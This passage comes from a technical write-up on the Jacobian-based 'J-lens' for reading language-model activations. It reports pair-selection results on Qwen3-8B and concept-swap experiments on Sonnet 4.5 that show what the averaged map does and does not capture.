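Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to express a concept, because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes that tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. The J-lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and using 1,000 brought only modest further gains.

The pairs of positions in the average contribute very unequally. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian from each source position to each later position in Qwen3-8B, and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the large values were on the diagonal, where an activation affects the output at its own position. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

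They then built versions of the lens from selected pairs, using 200 training examples for each version. The table gives averages over the six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues used. The "next token" column shows how many consecutive layers, counting back from the output, had a top reading that matched the true next token. The "concept" column shows the number of combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept was in the top 10.

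| Pairs included | Next token | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Dropping the weakest 80% of pairs made the concepts appear in more places, so much of the full average was noise for this purpose. Keeping only effects within the same position preserved most of the performance on both measures. Yan and colleagues had hoped that removing those effects would leave a lens that showed only concepts, but doing so lowered performance on both. A higher concept count shows only that a concept is visible in more places, and they do not report whether the filtered lens also improves ablations or swaps.

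The range of texts averaged over determines what information the linear map keeps. Hernandez and colleagues average over different subjects within one relation, so their map keeps the relation and can take a country to its capital. The J-lens averages over unrelated texts, so it can show that an activation represents France but not whether the prompt calls for France's capital, language or continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for another country in several such prompts, and ran similar tests with months, animals and number words. The same swap produced the appropriate answers to different questions in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. In the successful trials, the model's later layers supplied the relation missing from the averaged matrix.

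The same J-lens reading can therefore accompany different computations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or detect a switch of language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks. Swapping the "Spanish" representation for the "French" one changed the language the model named and its choice of author, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The averaged matrix was the same in all four tasks, so only the swap could show which answers depended on that representation.
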